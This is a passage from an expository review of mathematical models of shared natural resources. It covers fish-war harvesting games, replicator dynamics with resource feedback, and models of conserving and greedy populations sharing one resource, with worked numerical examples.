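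To see how much depends on this, replace the growth rule with one for a sparse stock that grows by a constant rate r each year, so that next year's stock is (1 + r) times what is left. The same four steps show that each user takes d times what is left, where d = (1 − b)/b is the user's discount rate, the yearly return that would just persuade them to wait. The stock then shrinks towards zero if

sum of all users' discount rates > r

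A user with a discount factor b of 0.96 has a discount rate d of about 0.042. If the stock's growth rate r is 0.4, nine such users can fish forever, but ten will gradually wipe out the stock. If four of five users have b = 0.96, the fifth ruins the stock if that user's b is below about 0.81, or below about 0.74 if the other four act as one. A user with b = 0.2 has a discount rate of 4, ten times r, and would destroy the stock whatever the others did. That user would also destroy a stock they owned alone, so privatising the lake would not help if they were the owner.

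Mitra and Sorger (2014), in *Extinction in common property resource models*, proved an exact condition for avoiding extinction in a game they could solve completely. The resource survives only if its growth rate when scarce is above a threshold that depends on the number of users and their discount rates. Later work by Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger added the cost of harvesting. In that work, an unmanaged commons collapses when it has too many users relative to that cost, and a more productive ecosystem can support more users. A fall in harvesting costs can therefore make a stable commons collapse even if nobody becomes greedier.

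Competition is more dangerous to a shared stock when the stock fluctuates randomly. In *De Finetti's control problem with competition* (2021), each user harvests such a stock only when it is above some threshold. With more competitors, the thresholds are lower and extinction comes sooner, even if the maximum total harvest rate stays the same.

Rational users do not always ruin a shared resource, though. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied all the equilibria of games like the fish war in which users' plans depend only on the current stock. They found that users need not take more than they would under the best joint plan, and gave an example in which users take too little. Such plans can encourage restraint by working like a threat. If everyone plans to fish much harder once the stock falls below some level, each user has a reason to keep it above that level.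 Dutta and Sundaram also proved that users are always worse off than they could be under a joint plan, so a healthy stock does not show that people are managing it well. In some models self-interest rules out ruin, as in Vahmian and Paarporn's game, where several greedy authorities never choose extraction rates high enough to destroy the resource.

### Users with unequal costs

Users can differ in their costs as well as their patience. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, modeled investors whose returns fall as total investment rises, as when falling groundwater forces everyone to drill deeper. If N investors cooperate, each one's payoff is proportional to 1/N. If they do not, each invests until investing more would no longer raise their own payoff. A typical investor's payoff is then proportional to 1/N², because both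 the amount each one invests and the profit per unit invested fall as 1/N. A few investors with unusually low costs, whom Gros calls oligarchs, can still make large profits.

In one of Gros's simulations, eighteen investors with similar costs earned 0.040 in total, against 0.231 if they had cooperated. Gros then added one investor whose costs were about a third lower than those of the cheapest of the eighteen. The newcomer earned 0.035, three of the others had to quit, and the remaining fifteen earned only 0.027 between them. The productivity of the resource fell only slightly, from 0.184 to 0.179, because some of the others left or invested less. In the fish war, by contrast, the impatient fisher does serious harm to both the stock and the other users. Gros's resource has no stock that can run out, however, so this model cannot show when a low-cost investor would cause a collapse.

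### How far to trust the fish war

The users in the fish war know the stock exactly, and their plans leave little room for error. Five patient users acting separately plan to take 84% of the stock. If they all overestimate it by a fifth, they will try to land 101% of it and empty the sea in one season. If one of them has b = 0.2, an overestimate of 8% is enough. Users who knew they could be wrong would probably be more careful, since an empty sea is their worst outcome, but users who were confident and wrong would not.

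The model also equates impatience with heavy fishing, but the evidence for that is mixed. Alderborn and Marín-Solano cite a study of Brazilian shrimp fishers in which impatient people used gear more likely to overexploit the fishing grounds. In a Zanzibar study they also cite, less patient fishers took less, possibly because they had invested less in boats and gear.

The most important restriction is that users cannot punish each other, because plans that depend only on the stock cannot single out whoever overfished last year. *The Great Fish War* (1982), a working paper with nearly the same title as the original, and Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let users respond to past behaviour, and Cave gives conditions under which the threat of retaliation supports a fully efficient outcome. Rettieva, in *Cooperation in Bioresource Management Problems*, surveys schemes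 of this kind. In the usual scheme, when one of two users breaks an agreement, the other retaliates by fishing harder, which also hurts the honest user. Rettieva and a colleague proposed that a referee instead shrink the offender's fishing territory. In their simulation, the offender's share of the water fell from a half to a tenth and its catch from 1,420 to 900 fish per period, while the honest user caught slightly more with less effort.

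Threatening to retaliate in later seasons works best on patient users, who are already the most inclined to conserve. If a user values next season's catch at b times this season's, a loss that repeats every season from the next one onwards weighs b/(1 − b) times as much as the same loss today. For a user with b = 0.96 that is 24 times as much, so almost any lasting penalty will outweigh one season's extra catch. For a user with b = 0.2 it is only a quarter as much, so the loss in each later season has to be more than four times what the user gains by cheating now. The other users would do better to stop such a person from fishing this season than to threaten their catch in later ones.

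## Models in which users copy success while the resource changes

The fishers in the fish war work out the best plan for all future seasons. Real users more often copy neighbours who earn more. Models of copying assume no foresight and need only two rules, one for how a behaviour spreads and one for how the resource responds.

### The replicator equation

The usual rule for the spread of a behaviour is the replicator equation. If x is the fraction of users who conserve, then

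dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff from conserving − payoff from heavy use)

The behaviour that earns more spreads, and it spreads faster when the difference in earnings is larger. The equation includes the factor x(1 − x) because people can copy a behaviour only if some already follow it and others don't. The factor is largest when the two behaviours are equally common and zero when one has disappeared. Biologists use the same equation to describe natural selection, with offspring in place of earnings.

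Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, combined this equation with a changing resource. Users meet in random pairs, and each user's payoff depends on both users' behaviour and the state of the resource. Their main example uses the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the two behaviours swap payoffs when the resource is depleted.

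| State of the resource | User's behaviour | Payoff if the partner conserves | Payoff if the partner uses heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Conserving | 3 | 0 |
| Rich | Heavy use | 5 | 1 |
| Depleted | Conserving | 5 | 1 |
| Depleted | Heavy use | 3 | 0 |

Suppose first that the resource stays rich whatever people do. A conserving user then earns 3x on average and a heavy user earns 4x + 1, so heavy use always earns 1 + x more, and a small minority of heavy users takes over. If they start as 1% of the population, they are half of it after 2.5 time units and 99% after another 4. (A time unit is how long a rare behaviour that earns 1 more than the common one takes to multiply 2.7-fold.) Average earnings fall from about 3 to about 1. The review *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) reports as a general result that conserving users die out when everyone meets everyone and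 payoffs are fixed.

### Plenty, heavy use, depletion, restraint

In the full model the resource has a level n between 0 (depleted) and 1 (rich), and the payoffs slide from one half of the table to the other as n changes. With the numbers above, the two equations are

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x))

The restoration ratio θ is how fast conserving users rebuild the resource compared with how fast heavy users degrade it. Weitz and colleagues set it to 2, so the resource improves whenever more than a third of users conserve. The number ε sets how fast the resource changes relative to behaviour, and a small ε means that behaviour changes much faster.

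When the resource is plentiful and nearly everyone conserves, heavy use has the higher payoff, so it spreads until hardly anyone conserves. The resource then runs down, and once its level n is below one half, conserving has the higher payoff. Conserving spreads while the resource is depleted, and the resource recovers. When it is plentiful again, so is the incentive to use it heavily.

The system stays still at one point, where a third of users conserve and n is one half. From any other mixed start it repeats the same loop forever, because n(1 − n) × [x(1 − x)/(1 + x)²]^ε stays constant. We can use this constant to calculate how low the resource falls. If 90% of users conserve at the start and n is 0.9, the resource falls to about 8% before recovering when ε is 0.1. When ε is 1, so that people copy one another ten times more slowly, it falls to about 2%.

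Fast copying is also dangerous because it can leave very few conserving users. With ε at 0.1, their share falls to about one in a million at its lowest, so a fleet of twenty boats would have none. In *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons*, Lin and Weitz (2019) simulated 10,000 separate individuals and found that chance can end the cycle by eliminating one behaviour, since nobody is then left to copy it from. If the conserving behaviour disappears, the resource collapses.

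### When the swings grow, fade or end in collapse

The endless loop depends on the symmetry of the payoff table. For other payoffs, four numbers determine the outcome, which Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) named in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*.

- The incentive to lead a gold rush is what a user gains by switching to heavy use when the resource is rich and everyone else conserves.
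- The incentive to follow a gold rush is the gain from the same switch when everyone else has already made it.
- The incentive to lead an environmental movement is what a user gains by starting to conserve when the resource is depleted and everyone else uses it heavily.
- The incentive to follow an environmental movement is the gain from that switch when everyone else already conserves.

When all four incentives are positive, the system either keeps cycling or settles down. Weitz and colleagues proved that the swings grow if the product of the two incentives to follow exceeds the product of the two incentives to lead. If it is smaller, the swings fade and the resource settles at an intermediate level. The table shows their examples, with θ at 2, and adds one case of collapse.

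| Lead rush | Follow rush | Lead movement | Follow movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | The same loop for ever |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | Swings grow towards full depletion |
| 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.5 | Resource settles at about 40% |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Collapse |

A strong reward for following makes a change in behaviour speed up and overshoot, while a strong reward for leading makes some users switch back early. When the oscillations grow, the system spends longer near each successive extreme before jumping to the next, and each visit to the depleted state comes closer to zero. Weitz and colleagues call this an oscillating tragedy of the commons. The resource always comes back, but only because in the model it can recover from any level above zero. A stock with a strong Allee effect would be lost on one of the early swings.

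In the last row, when the resource is depleted, a conserving user among others who conserve earns 5 and a heavy user among them earns 3. But a lone conserving user among heavy users earns 0 while they earn 1. Conserving therefore earns more than heavy use only if more than a third of the population already conserves. Suppose that 90% conserve when the resource is low. The resource recovers, heavy use starts to earn more and spreads to nearly everyone, and the resource runs down again with almost no conserving users left. They now earn less than their neighbours, so nobody copies them, and the resource goes to zero.

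This is why Weitz and colleagues conclude that restraint has to be advantageous when others do not restrain themselves. In their model, heavy users deplete the resource, so the first to conserve do so among heavy users and don't receive the reward for conserving together, however large it is. Their real-world examples of the right incentive include vaccination, which becomes more worthwhile when other people's refusals lead to outbreaks, and bacteria that make a shared nutrient, which may have an advantage when the nutrient is scarce.

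The resource can recover only if there is a positive incentive to lead, but that incentive alone is not enough. Suppose that, while the resource is depleted, the first user to conserve gains 1 but the last would lose 3 by joining in. The share of users who conserve then levels off at a quarter, below the third needed for recovery, and the resource stays depleted. If the last user would lose only 1, the share moves toward one half and the resource recovers. The share then falls back to a third, because heavy use becomes more attractive as the stock grows.

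### Resources that grow by themselves

In the model of Weitz and colleagues, the resource changes only in response to people's behavior, rising when enough of them conserve and falling otherwise, whatever its current level. Some resources also change on their own, as when fish breed or pollution decays, and Tilman and colleagues showed that including these processes changes the results.

In their version, the resource always moves towards a level that depends on the current mix of users. For a fishery, n = 1 is the stock that remains if everyone fishes lightly, and n = 0 is the stock if everyone fishes heavily. They assume this lower stock is above zero, so their fishery can be overfished but cannot collapse.

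Cycles still need the incentives to follow to outweigh the incentives to lead, but now the resource must also change slowly compared with behaviour. In one of their examples, a pollutant decays by itself, the incentives to lead and follow a rush are 2 and 1, and the incentives to lead and follow a movement are 1 and 3. Their equations give cycles only if the pollution closes less than about 6.5% of the gap to its new level per time unit. If it responds faster, the incentives change before everyone has switched, and the system settles.

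In the earlier model of Weitz and colleagues, the speed of the resource affects how deep the swings are but not whether they last. Tilman and colleagues explain this by treating the environment as many separate units, such as fish that either hide or come out depending on how their predators feed. The earlier model is the case where every unit responds at exactly the same share of conserving users. If the units respond at different shares, the resource tends to return to some middle level. This tendency can stop the swings, and its strength depends on the speed of the resource. Exactly equal thresholds must be rare, so the result that speed can affect whether the swings last is probably the better guide to real resources.

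When neither kind of leader gains anything, the outcome depends on the initial state. The population either keeps conserving, with a plentiful resource, or keeps overusing, with a depleted one.

Tilman and colleagues also examined ordinary harvesting, where a user's profit is the value of the catch minus the cost of the effort. They found that this model never produces cycles of boom and bust. A user's profit from extra effort depends on the stock and not directly on what the neighbours do, so a user gains as much by following others in changing effort as by leading them. The stock settles at an intermediate level with both kinds of user present.

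For example, suppose that fishing in the lake with proportional catches breaks even at a stock of 150 tonnes. When the stock is above that level, heavy boats earn more than light ones and others copy them, but when it is below, heavy boats lose more. Copying therefore pushes the stock towards 150 tonnes, where the fleet's total effort has to be 0.34 and 17.5% of the boats, or three or four of the twenty, fish heavily. Heavy boats never become a majority, but the fleet lands 51 tonnes a year instead of 100 and makes no profit, as in Gordon's open fishery.

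Letting the price fall when catches are large did not produce cycles either, since a low price hurts all harvesters alike. Cycles did appear when harvesters were rewarded for following others because a method became more efficient the more people used it, for example when they learned from one another.

*Resonant Amplification of Demographic Noise in Stochastic Common-Pool Resource Dynamics* (Caruso, Menegazzo and colleagues, 2026) models users who lean towards heavy use when the stock is high and towards restraint when it is low. With very many users, three quarters end up conserving and the stock settles at a constant level. With only 200 users, random changes of behaviour keep disturbing the system, and both the stock and the share of conserving users go up and down indefinitely. If users change behaviour slowly, the system hardly tends to overshoot.

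Caruso and colleagues compared this with records of national fish landings and matched the different cycles of rich and poor countries. The match is weak evidence, because in 162 of the series the strongest cycle was the longest that a 63-year record can show, and a simple rise or fall over the whole record would produce the same result. Only 11 series had a shorter strongest cycle, of about 31 years.

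### How a small group of heavy users becomes a majority

In the harvesting model of Tilman and colleagues, costs protect the resource. *Impact of resource availability and conformity effect on sustainability of common-pool resources* leaves out these costs and sets each user's payoff equal to their catch, so heavy users earn more at every stock level.

The model measures effort in multiples of the break-even level. If conserving users take eC and non-conserving users take eD, the resource survives from any starting stock when the starting share of conserving users is above

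(eD − 1) / (eD − eC)

When eC is 0.5 and eD is 1.5, this critical starting share is one half. It equals one minus the critical share in the fixed-behaviour model, because it counts conserving users instead of heavy ones.

This result holds only if users tend to copy whoever earns less. Each user compares payoffs with a neighbour and switches with a probability that depends on a "greed" parameter, w. If w is negative, users tend to copy the lower earner, so conserving spreads, and the formula gives the share at which success is certain. If w is zero, the comparison makes no difference and the share of conserving users stays where it started. If w is positive, users copy whoever earns more, which is what the replicator equation normally describes, and every mixed population ends in collapse regardless of its starting share of conserving users.

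It is worth following one such collapse. Take the same efforts, let the stock begin at half of what the water can hold, which is where conserving users alone would keep it, and let 5% of the users be heavy. If nobody copied them, the stock would drop from 50% to 45% of capacity and stay there. With w at 1 and a resource growth rate of 2, the model's equations give this path:

| Share of heavy users | Stock, as a share of capacity |
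|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 62% | 0% |

The heavy users become a majority only when most of the fish are gone. At the end, 38% of users still conserve, because imitation slows as the catches they compare shrink. Someone who surveyed this fishery after its collapse would find that most users had taken too much, even though 95% of all users had conserved at the start.

Simulations on social networks, in which users compare themselves only with the people they are linked to, gave the same results. This is as expected, because everyone draws on one stock and a heavy user always earns more than a conserving one, whoever their neighbours are.

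The resource can survive under other copying rules. If users favour restraint when the stock is below half its capacity and heavy use when it is above, the critical starting share of conserving users is the same as when nobody changes behaviour. If users follow the majority, the critical share is the formula's value or one half, whichever is larger. Conformity therefore does harm when the resource could have survived a majority of heavy users. With efforts of 0.3 and 1.1, for example, 12.5% of users would need to conserve if behaviour were fixed, but half would need to start out conserving under conformity. A conserving majority draws heavy users back to restraint, which is the reverse of what happens when people copy success.

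### Adding thresholds and a changing number of users

*The role of the Allee effect in common-pool resource and its sustainability* keeps the copying of higher earners but gives the resource a strong Allee effect. With the same efforts of 0.5 and 1.5 and a threshold at 10% of capacity, the resource can survive even though nearly everyone ends up a heavy user. If the stock starts at 50% of capacity and half of the users conserve at first, it settles at about 78%. If it starts at 20% with the same mix of users, it collapses. With the threshold at 30%, the resource always collapses.

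Both outcomes depend much more on the threshold than on the minority. The growth formula divides by the threshold, so a lower threshold also makes the resource more productive. With a 10% threshold, the resource can sustain an average effort of about 2.0, more than the heavy users exert. With a 30% threshold, it can sustain only 0.41, less than the conserving users exert, so even a population with no heavy users would destroy it.

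The same study also modeled users who respond to the state of the resource instead of one another's earnings. They all switch to restraint when the stock is below the threshold, and become more likely to use the resource heavily as the stock rises. This widened the range of conditions in which the resource can survive. With a threshold of 10% and heavy users at 2.5, the resource always collapses if users copy higher earners, but users who respond to the stock can sustain it if the starting conditions are good enough.

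*Eco-evolutionary games for harvesting self-renewing common resource* models a resource whose growth rate lies between the low and high harvest rates, and lets the number of harvesters grow or shrink with their payoffs. When the number of harvesters is fixed, collapse lasts if nobody gains by being the first to switch to the low harvest rate, and a full resource lasts if nobody gains by being the first to switch to the high rate. If both conditions hold, the starting state determines which outcome occurs.

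When the number of users can change, competition among them also affects the outcome. Suppose that in a depleted state a conserving user among heavy users earns 1.2 and a heavy user earns 1. Because the conserving user earns more, the resource can recover in the fixed-number model. But if competition with heavy users kills conserving users at a rate 50% higher than it kills heavy ones, the depleted resource supports fewer conserving users than heavy ones (1.2/1.5 is 0.8, against 1), and collapse becomes a lasting outcome. With other death rates, a resource that would collapse under a fixed number of users survives. The model leaves out the most familiar danger of a growing population, that more users take more, because its total harvest depends on the mix of users and not on how many there are.

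### When users meet only their neighbours

Most of these results assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but herders and fishers mostly deal with the same few people. This could help conserving users, who can earn more when surrounded by others like them.

*Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations* (Wang, Chen and Szolnoki, 2025) gives each user in the model of Weitz and colleagues a fixed number of neighbours, k. Users reproduce according to payoff, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. This adds one term to the difference in payoffs. For the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the advantage of heavy use in a rich resource rises from 1 + x to 1 + x + 3/(k − 2). The added term never changes the sign of the difference, so the endless cycle persists with any number of neighbours.

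In other cases the number of neighbours makes a large difference. In an example from Wang and colleagues, when the resource is rich, a conserving user gets a payoff of 3 among other conserving users and 1 among heavy users, while a heavy user gets 4.9 among conserving users and 0 among other heavy users. When the resource is depleted, the two behaviours again swap payoffs, so a lone conserving user among heavy users gets less than they do. The restoration ratio is 1.8. If everyone meets everyone, the resource collapses when fewer than about 34% of users conserve at the start, and cycles when more do. If each user has three neighbours, it collapses only when fewer than about 3.4% conserve at the start.

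Wang and colleagues found that when the resource can settle as either full or depleted, having more neighbours widens the range of starting conditions that lead to a full resource if conserving users restore it quickly, but narrows that range if they restore it slowly.

In *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback*, Betz, Fu and Masuda (2026) gave each pair of linked users its own local resource, either rich or depleted. When everyone is linked to everyone, the model can have two lasting outcomes, full conservation or none, or it can cycle. When each user has only a few links, the two outcomes can merge into a steady mix of conserving and non-conserving users, and the cycles can fade.

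Lin and Weitz placed 10,000 users on a square grid where each interacts with four neighbours. When conserving pays only among others who conserve, the fully mixed model always ends in collapse, but local interaction often saved the resource. A patch of conserving users can sustain itself because those inside it mostly meet one another. The rule that conserving must pay among heavy users therefore applies only to populations in which everyone mixes. When conserving pays only among heavy users, local interaction narrowed the range of payoffs that avoid collapse.

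The outcome also depended on how fast the resource spread. When it stayed put, conserving users advanced in a widening ring and left rich ground behind them, which heavy users then invaded. When it spread slowly, small groups of conserving users moved about with patches of resource around them, and heavy users chased them. When it spread instantly over the whole grid, as fish might in a single lake, the conserving users formed one large cluster that grew and shrank in larger and larger swings until it died out.

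## Models of a conserving population that shares a resource with non-conserving ones

In the models of copying, any user can switch between restraint and heavy use. But some commons have a group that never changes its behavior, such as a foreign fleet that ignores the limits a coastal fleet observes. Paarporn and Nelson model this situation with a responsible population 1, which could sustain the resource alone, and an irresponsible population 2. They ask how much population 2 can take before the resource collapses.

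### Two populations, one resource

Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of each population that conserve, and let n be the level of the resource, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (full). The model has three equations:

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁) × g₁

dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − x₂) × g₂

dn/dt = ε n(1 − n) × [θ₁x₁ − α₁(1 − x₁) + θ₂x₂ − α₂(1 − x₂)]

The first two are replicator equations, one for each population, so people copy only members of their own population. The payoff difference g₁ is what a conserving member of population 1 earns minus what a heavy user in population 1 earns, and g₂ is the same difference in population 2. The restoration rate θ₁ is how fast population 1 would rebuild the resource if all its members conserved, and the extraction rate α₁ is how fast it would degrade the resource if none did. The rates θ₂ and α₂ do the same for population 2. A small ε again means that behaviour changes much faster than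 the resource. (In their later paper, Vahmian and Paarporn print the resource equation with a bracket in the wrong place.)

The payoff differences depend on the four incentives to lead or follow a gold rush or an environmental movement. For population 1,

g₁ = (1 − n) × [x₁ × follow movement + (1 − x₁) × lead movement] − n × [x₁ × lead rush + (1 − x₁) × follow rush]

When the resource is nearly full, only the two gold-rush incentives matter, and heavy use has the higher payoff. The two movement incentives are the only ones that matter when it is nearly empty, and Paarporn and Nelson treat them as a policy that a government can set, for example by subsidising electric vehicles when the air is bad. Both movement incentives are negative in population 2, so heavy use has the higher payoff there at every resource level, and the conserving users eventually disappear.

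After that, the bracket in the resource equation equals (θ₁ − α₂)x₁ − (α₁ + α₂)(1 − x₁). Population 1 is therefore equivalent to a single population with a restoration rate lower by α₂ and an extraction rate higher by α₂. Most of what follows comes from substituting these rates into the single-population model.

### When the resource survives

In Paarporn and Nelson's simulations, θ₁ is 0.75 and α₁ is 1. When the resource is full, the first member of population 1 to switch to heavy use gains 10 and the last gains 6. Suppose that when the resource is depleted, the first member to conserve gains 3, while the last loses 0.5 under a weaker policy and gains 1 under a stronger one.

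If population 2 takes nothing, the resource holds steady when 57% of population 1 conserves. The resource settles at the level where, with that share conserving, conservation and heavy use have equal payoffs. If population 2 extracts more, a larger share of population 1 has to conserve to keep the resource steady, and people do so only if the resource is scarcer.

| Extraction rate of population 2 | Share of population 1 that must conserve | Lasting level, weaker policy | Lasting level, stronger policy |
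|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 0.108 | 0.183 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0.064 | 0.157 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 0.021 | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 0 | 0.120 |
| 0.75 | 100% | 0 | up to 0.091 |
| 0.76 | more than 100% | 0 | 0 |

The levels are low even when population 2 takes nothing, because heavy use when the resource is full brings much larger rewards than restraint when it is empty.

If α₂ exceeds θ₁, the resource collapses under any policy.

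The resource can also collapse when α₂ is below θ₁, if the incentives in population 1 are too weak. Under the weaker policy, when the resource is depleted, members of population 1 gain by conserving only while fewer than 86% of them conserve. If population 2 extracts at a rate of 0.5, 86% of population 1 must conserve to hold the resource steady, and at higher rates more must. Conservation in population 1 stops at 86%, so at those higher rates the resource runs out with 86% still conserving, although full conservation would have saved it.

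The policy therefore has to do more as population 2 extracts more. When nobody else uses the resource, population 1 can sustain it even if the last member to conserve loses up to 2.25. The largest tolerable loss falls to 1.375 when α₂ is 0.2, and to zero as α₂ approaches 0.75.

When α₂ equals θ₁ exactly, the final resource level under the stronger policy depends on the starting state. Everyone in population 1 ends up conserving, restoration and extraction cancel out, and the resource stays at the level it has reached, between 0 and 0.091. Under the weaker policy, the resource collapses. At every other value of α₂, the theorem gives a single lasting resource level, unlike the models with fixed catches.

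Paarporn and Nelson proved that the resource collapses when α₂ is above θ₁, from any start in which each population contains both kinds of user. This happens because conserving users in population 2 eventually become too few to matter, after which the resource falls whatever population 1 does. For the other cases, they showed only that the system returns to the lasting state after a small disturbance. A path that starts far away might never reach that state, for example because it circles forever. This is unlikely, because population 1 ends up following the single-population equations with altered rates. Betz, Fu and Masuda (2024), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback in a Network with Two Communities*, cite a later proof that those equations have no limit cycle (a loop that attracts nearby paths).

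### Gradual and abrupt collapse

Under the weaker policy, the resource shrinks smoothly to zero as α₂ rises, so a manager who tracked its level would have warning of the collapse. Under the stronger policy, about half of the original level is left when α₂ is 0.75, and nothing is left at 0.76. The stronger policy protects the resource over a wider range of extraction rates, but the manager would get less warning at the end of that range. Which pattern occurs depends on whether the last member of population 1 gains by joining the conservers. If so, all of population 1 is conserving before the resource runs out, and it cannot cut its extraction any further after that point.

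The table shows a sudden drop in the resource's final level, but the resource may take a long time to reach that level. When ε is 0.1, as in Paarporn and Nelson's simulations, a resource that starts at 0.091 takes about 740 time units to halve at an extraction rate of 0.76 and about 10 at a rate of 1.5. Cutting extraction back below 0.75 at any point during the decline lets the resource recover, because the level never reaches zero in this model.

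### From rates to numbers of people

The rates θ₁ and α₂ belong to whole populations, so the condition for collapse does not by itself give a number of people. Suppose that each heavy user in population 2 extracts k times as much as one conserving user restores. If population 2 makes up a share s of all users, it extracts more than population 1 can restore when ks exceeds 1 − s, which gives a critical share of

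1 / (1 + k)

If k is 4, the critical share is 20%. In a community of 100, twenty heavy users extract 80 units, which is the most the other eighty people can restore. The critical share falls to 10% if k is 9 and to 5% if k is 19.

The same formula gives the critical share in the harvest models with fixed behaviour. In the lake with fixed catches, each boat's share of the maximum sustainable yield was 5 tonnes. A conserving boat landed 4 tonnes, 1 less than its share, and a heavy boat landed 12, 7 more than its share. So k is 7 and the critical share is 12.5%, as before.

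The formula assumes that everyone in population 1 conserves when it matters. Under the weaker policy, not everyone does, and the resource collapses once population 2 extracts two thirds of what population 1 could restore. If k is 4, the critical share under this policy is one seventh, or about 14%.

A small minority can cause a collapse only if its members extract more than ordinary heavy users do. In the example, a heavy user in population 1 extracts only a third more than a conserving user restores. If the members of population 2 took no more than that, they would have to make up more than 43% of all users to cause a collapse.

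### How much a greedy population can get away with

Paarporn and Nelson then added an authority that chooses α₂ for population 2, as a government might by regulating fishing or water use. The authority tries to maximise the product of its extraction rate and the long-run level of the resource. If it extracts too little, it gives up income, and if it extracts too much, it shrinks the resource it depends on.

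Under the weaker policy, the authority earns the most at an extraction rate of about 0.25, half the rate that would destroy the resource. This leaves the resource at 0.054, half the level it would otherwise have. Under the stronger policy, the authority's income keeps rising until α₂ reaches 0.75, so the best rate is the highest the resource can survive. Paarporn and Nelson derived the boundary between these cases. With the other numbers unchanged, the best rate is at the edge of collapse if the last member of population 1 gains at least 0.95 by conserving.

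An authority that extracts at exactly 0.75 needs perfect knowledge and some luck, since the final level could be anything up to 0.091. Paarporn and Nelson assume that it expects the highest of these levels. Extracting at 0.70 instead would lower its income by less than 1%, while any rate above 0.75 eventually leaves it with no income.

### Which kind of restraint to reward

Population 1 could respond by rewarding people more for conserving, either when others conserve or when others do not. Paarporn and Nelson compared small increases of each kind numerically, letting the authority of population 2 readjust its extraction each time. They found, but did not prove, that the first kind usually raises the resource more. The exceptions occurred near the boundary where extraction at the edge of collapse becomes the best choice, and only when the last user to join a gold rush gains much less than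 the first.

If the weaker policy's reward for mutual restraint is increased by 1, the resource settles at 0.078 instead of 0.054, and population 2 would have to extract at a rate above 0.75 to destroy it. If the reward for lone restraint is increased by 1 instead, the resource settles at 0.074, and population 2 can destroy it by extracting at a rate of 0.56.

Mutual restraint matters more than lone restraint because population 2 forces most of population 1 to conserve. At least 57% must always conserve, and 71% do at the authority's best rate under the weaker policy. Conservers therefore mostly meet other conservers, so a reward for conserving among heavy users rarely applies. When extraction is at the edge of collapse, everyone in population 1 conserves, and a slightly larger reward for lone restraint has no effect.

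Both this and the conclusion of Weitz and colleagues that people must gain from restraint when others show none hold in Paarporn and Nelson's model, although they seem to conflict. If the first person to conserve gained nothing, population 1 could not sustain the resource even on its own. Once that first gain is positive, further increases help more if they go to people who start conserving later.

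This advice has two limits. Too large a reward for following causes growing swings, and in this example the threshold is 5, however much population 2 extracts. The comparison also ignores cost. If the rewards are subsidies, the extra reward for mutual restraint costs population 1 about four times as much as the one for lone restraint, because far more meetings qualify for it. In this example, rewarding lone restraint raises the resource level more per unit spent, but it protects less well against a population 2 that extracts more than is in its own interest.

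### Several greedy authorities

In Vahmian and Paarporn's game with M greedy populations, each has an authority that sets its extraction rate to maximise the product of that rate and the resource level.

The outcome is easiest to follow for a policy under which, in a depleted resource, the first member of population 1 to conserve gains 3 and the last loses 1. With the other numbers as before, the resource then falls in a straight line from 0.079, when nobody else extracts, to zero, when total extraction A reaches 0.3125:

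resource level = 0.079 × (1 − A/0.3125)

An authority's best reply is to take half the difference between 0.3125 and the total the others take. If all M authorities do this, each takes 0.3125/(M + 1), and the resource settles at 0.079/(M + 1).

| Greedy authorities | Each one's extraction rate | Total extraction rate | Resource level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.040 |
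| 4 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.016 |
| 9 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.008 |

As the number of authorities grows, the resource approaches zero. Nine authorities together earn about a third of what a single one would, because each bears only part of the damage it does.

Vahmian and Paarporn proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium in which all authorities extract at the same rate and the resource survives, and infinitely many in which the resource does not survive. Suppose that four authorities each extract at 0.15. Any three of them together take 0.45, which is more than the resource can bear. No authority can save it alone, even by stopping altogether, so none has a reason to change. If two of the four stopped together, the other two would take 0.30 and the resource would survive, though barely.

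Self-interest keeps greedy authorities from destroying the resource only if they start from moderate extraction. Vahmian and Paarporn's condition for a ruinous equilibrium is that the others' combined extraction exceeds population 1's restoration rate, which is 0.75 here. That condition is too strict when the last member of population 1 loses by conserving. Combined extraction of 0.3125 is enough in this example, by their own formula for what the resource can bear.

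The policy of population 1 determines what happens to the resource as the number of greedy authorities grows. If the last member gains nothing or loses by conserving, the resource level tends to zero. If the last member gains, total extraction tends to θ₁, and the resource level tends to a positive value equal to the last member's gain divided by the sum of that gain and the first user's gain from starting a gold rush. Under the stronger policy this value is 1/(1 + 10), or 0.091, and the resource is at that level with one or more greedy authorities. If the last member gains 0.5, the level is 0.078 with one greedy authority and 0.048 with three or more.

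Under the stronger policy, each authority's best choice is to take exactly what the others leave of the 0.75, so any division of it is an equilibrium. Two authorities could take 0.375 each, or one could take 0.70 and the other 0.05. The model does not determine who gets what, and countries sharing a real river or fishery would probably fight over their shares.

### Models in which both communities respond

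Gong, Gao and Cao (2018) gave a simpler precursor to Paarporn and Nelson's condition in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics for Two Interacting Populations under Environmental Feedback*, which studies users who interact only with members of the other population. In one of its examples, the payoffs always lead one population to full conservation and the other to full heavy use. Heavy use degrades the resource at a rate of 1. The resource fills up if the conserving population's restoration rate is above 1, vanishes if it is below 1, and stays at its current level if the two rates are equal. Because the conserving population does not react to the state of the resource, intermediate levels last only if the rates are exactly equal.

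In *Evolutionary dynamics of two communities under environmental feedback*, Kawano, Gong and colleagues (2019) modelled two communities that both become more inclined to conserve as the resource gets scarcer. They proved that the mix of behaviours in each community and the resource level then cycle forever, and that the size of the cycles depends on the starting state. Neither behaviour dies out in either community, and the resource never disappears.

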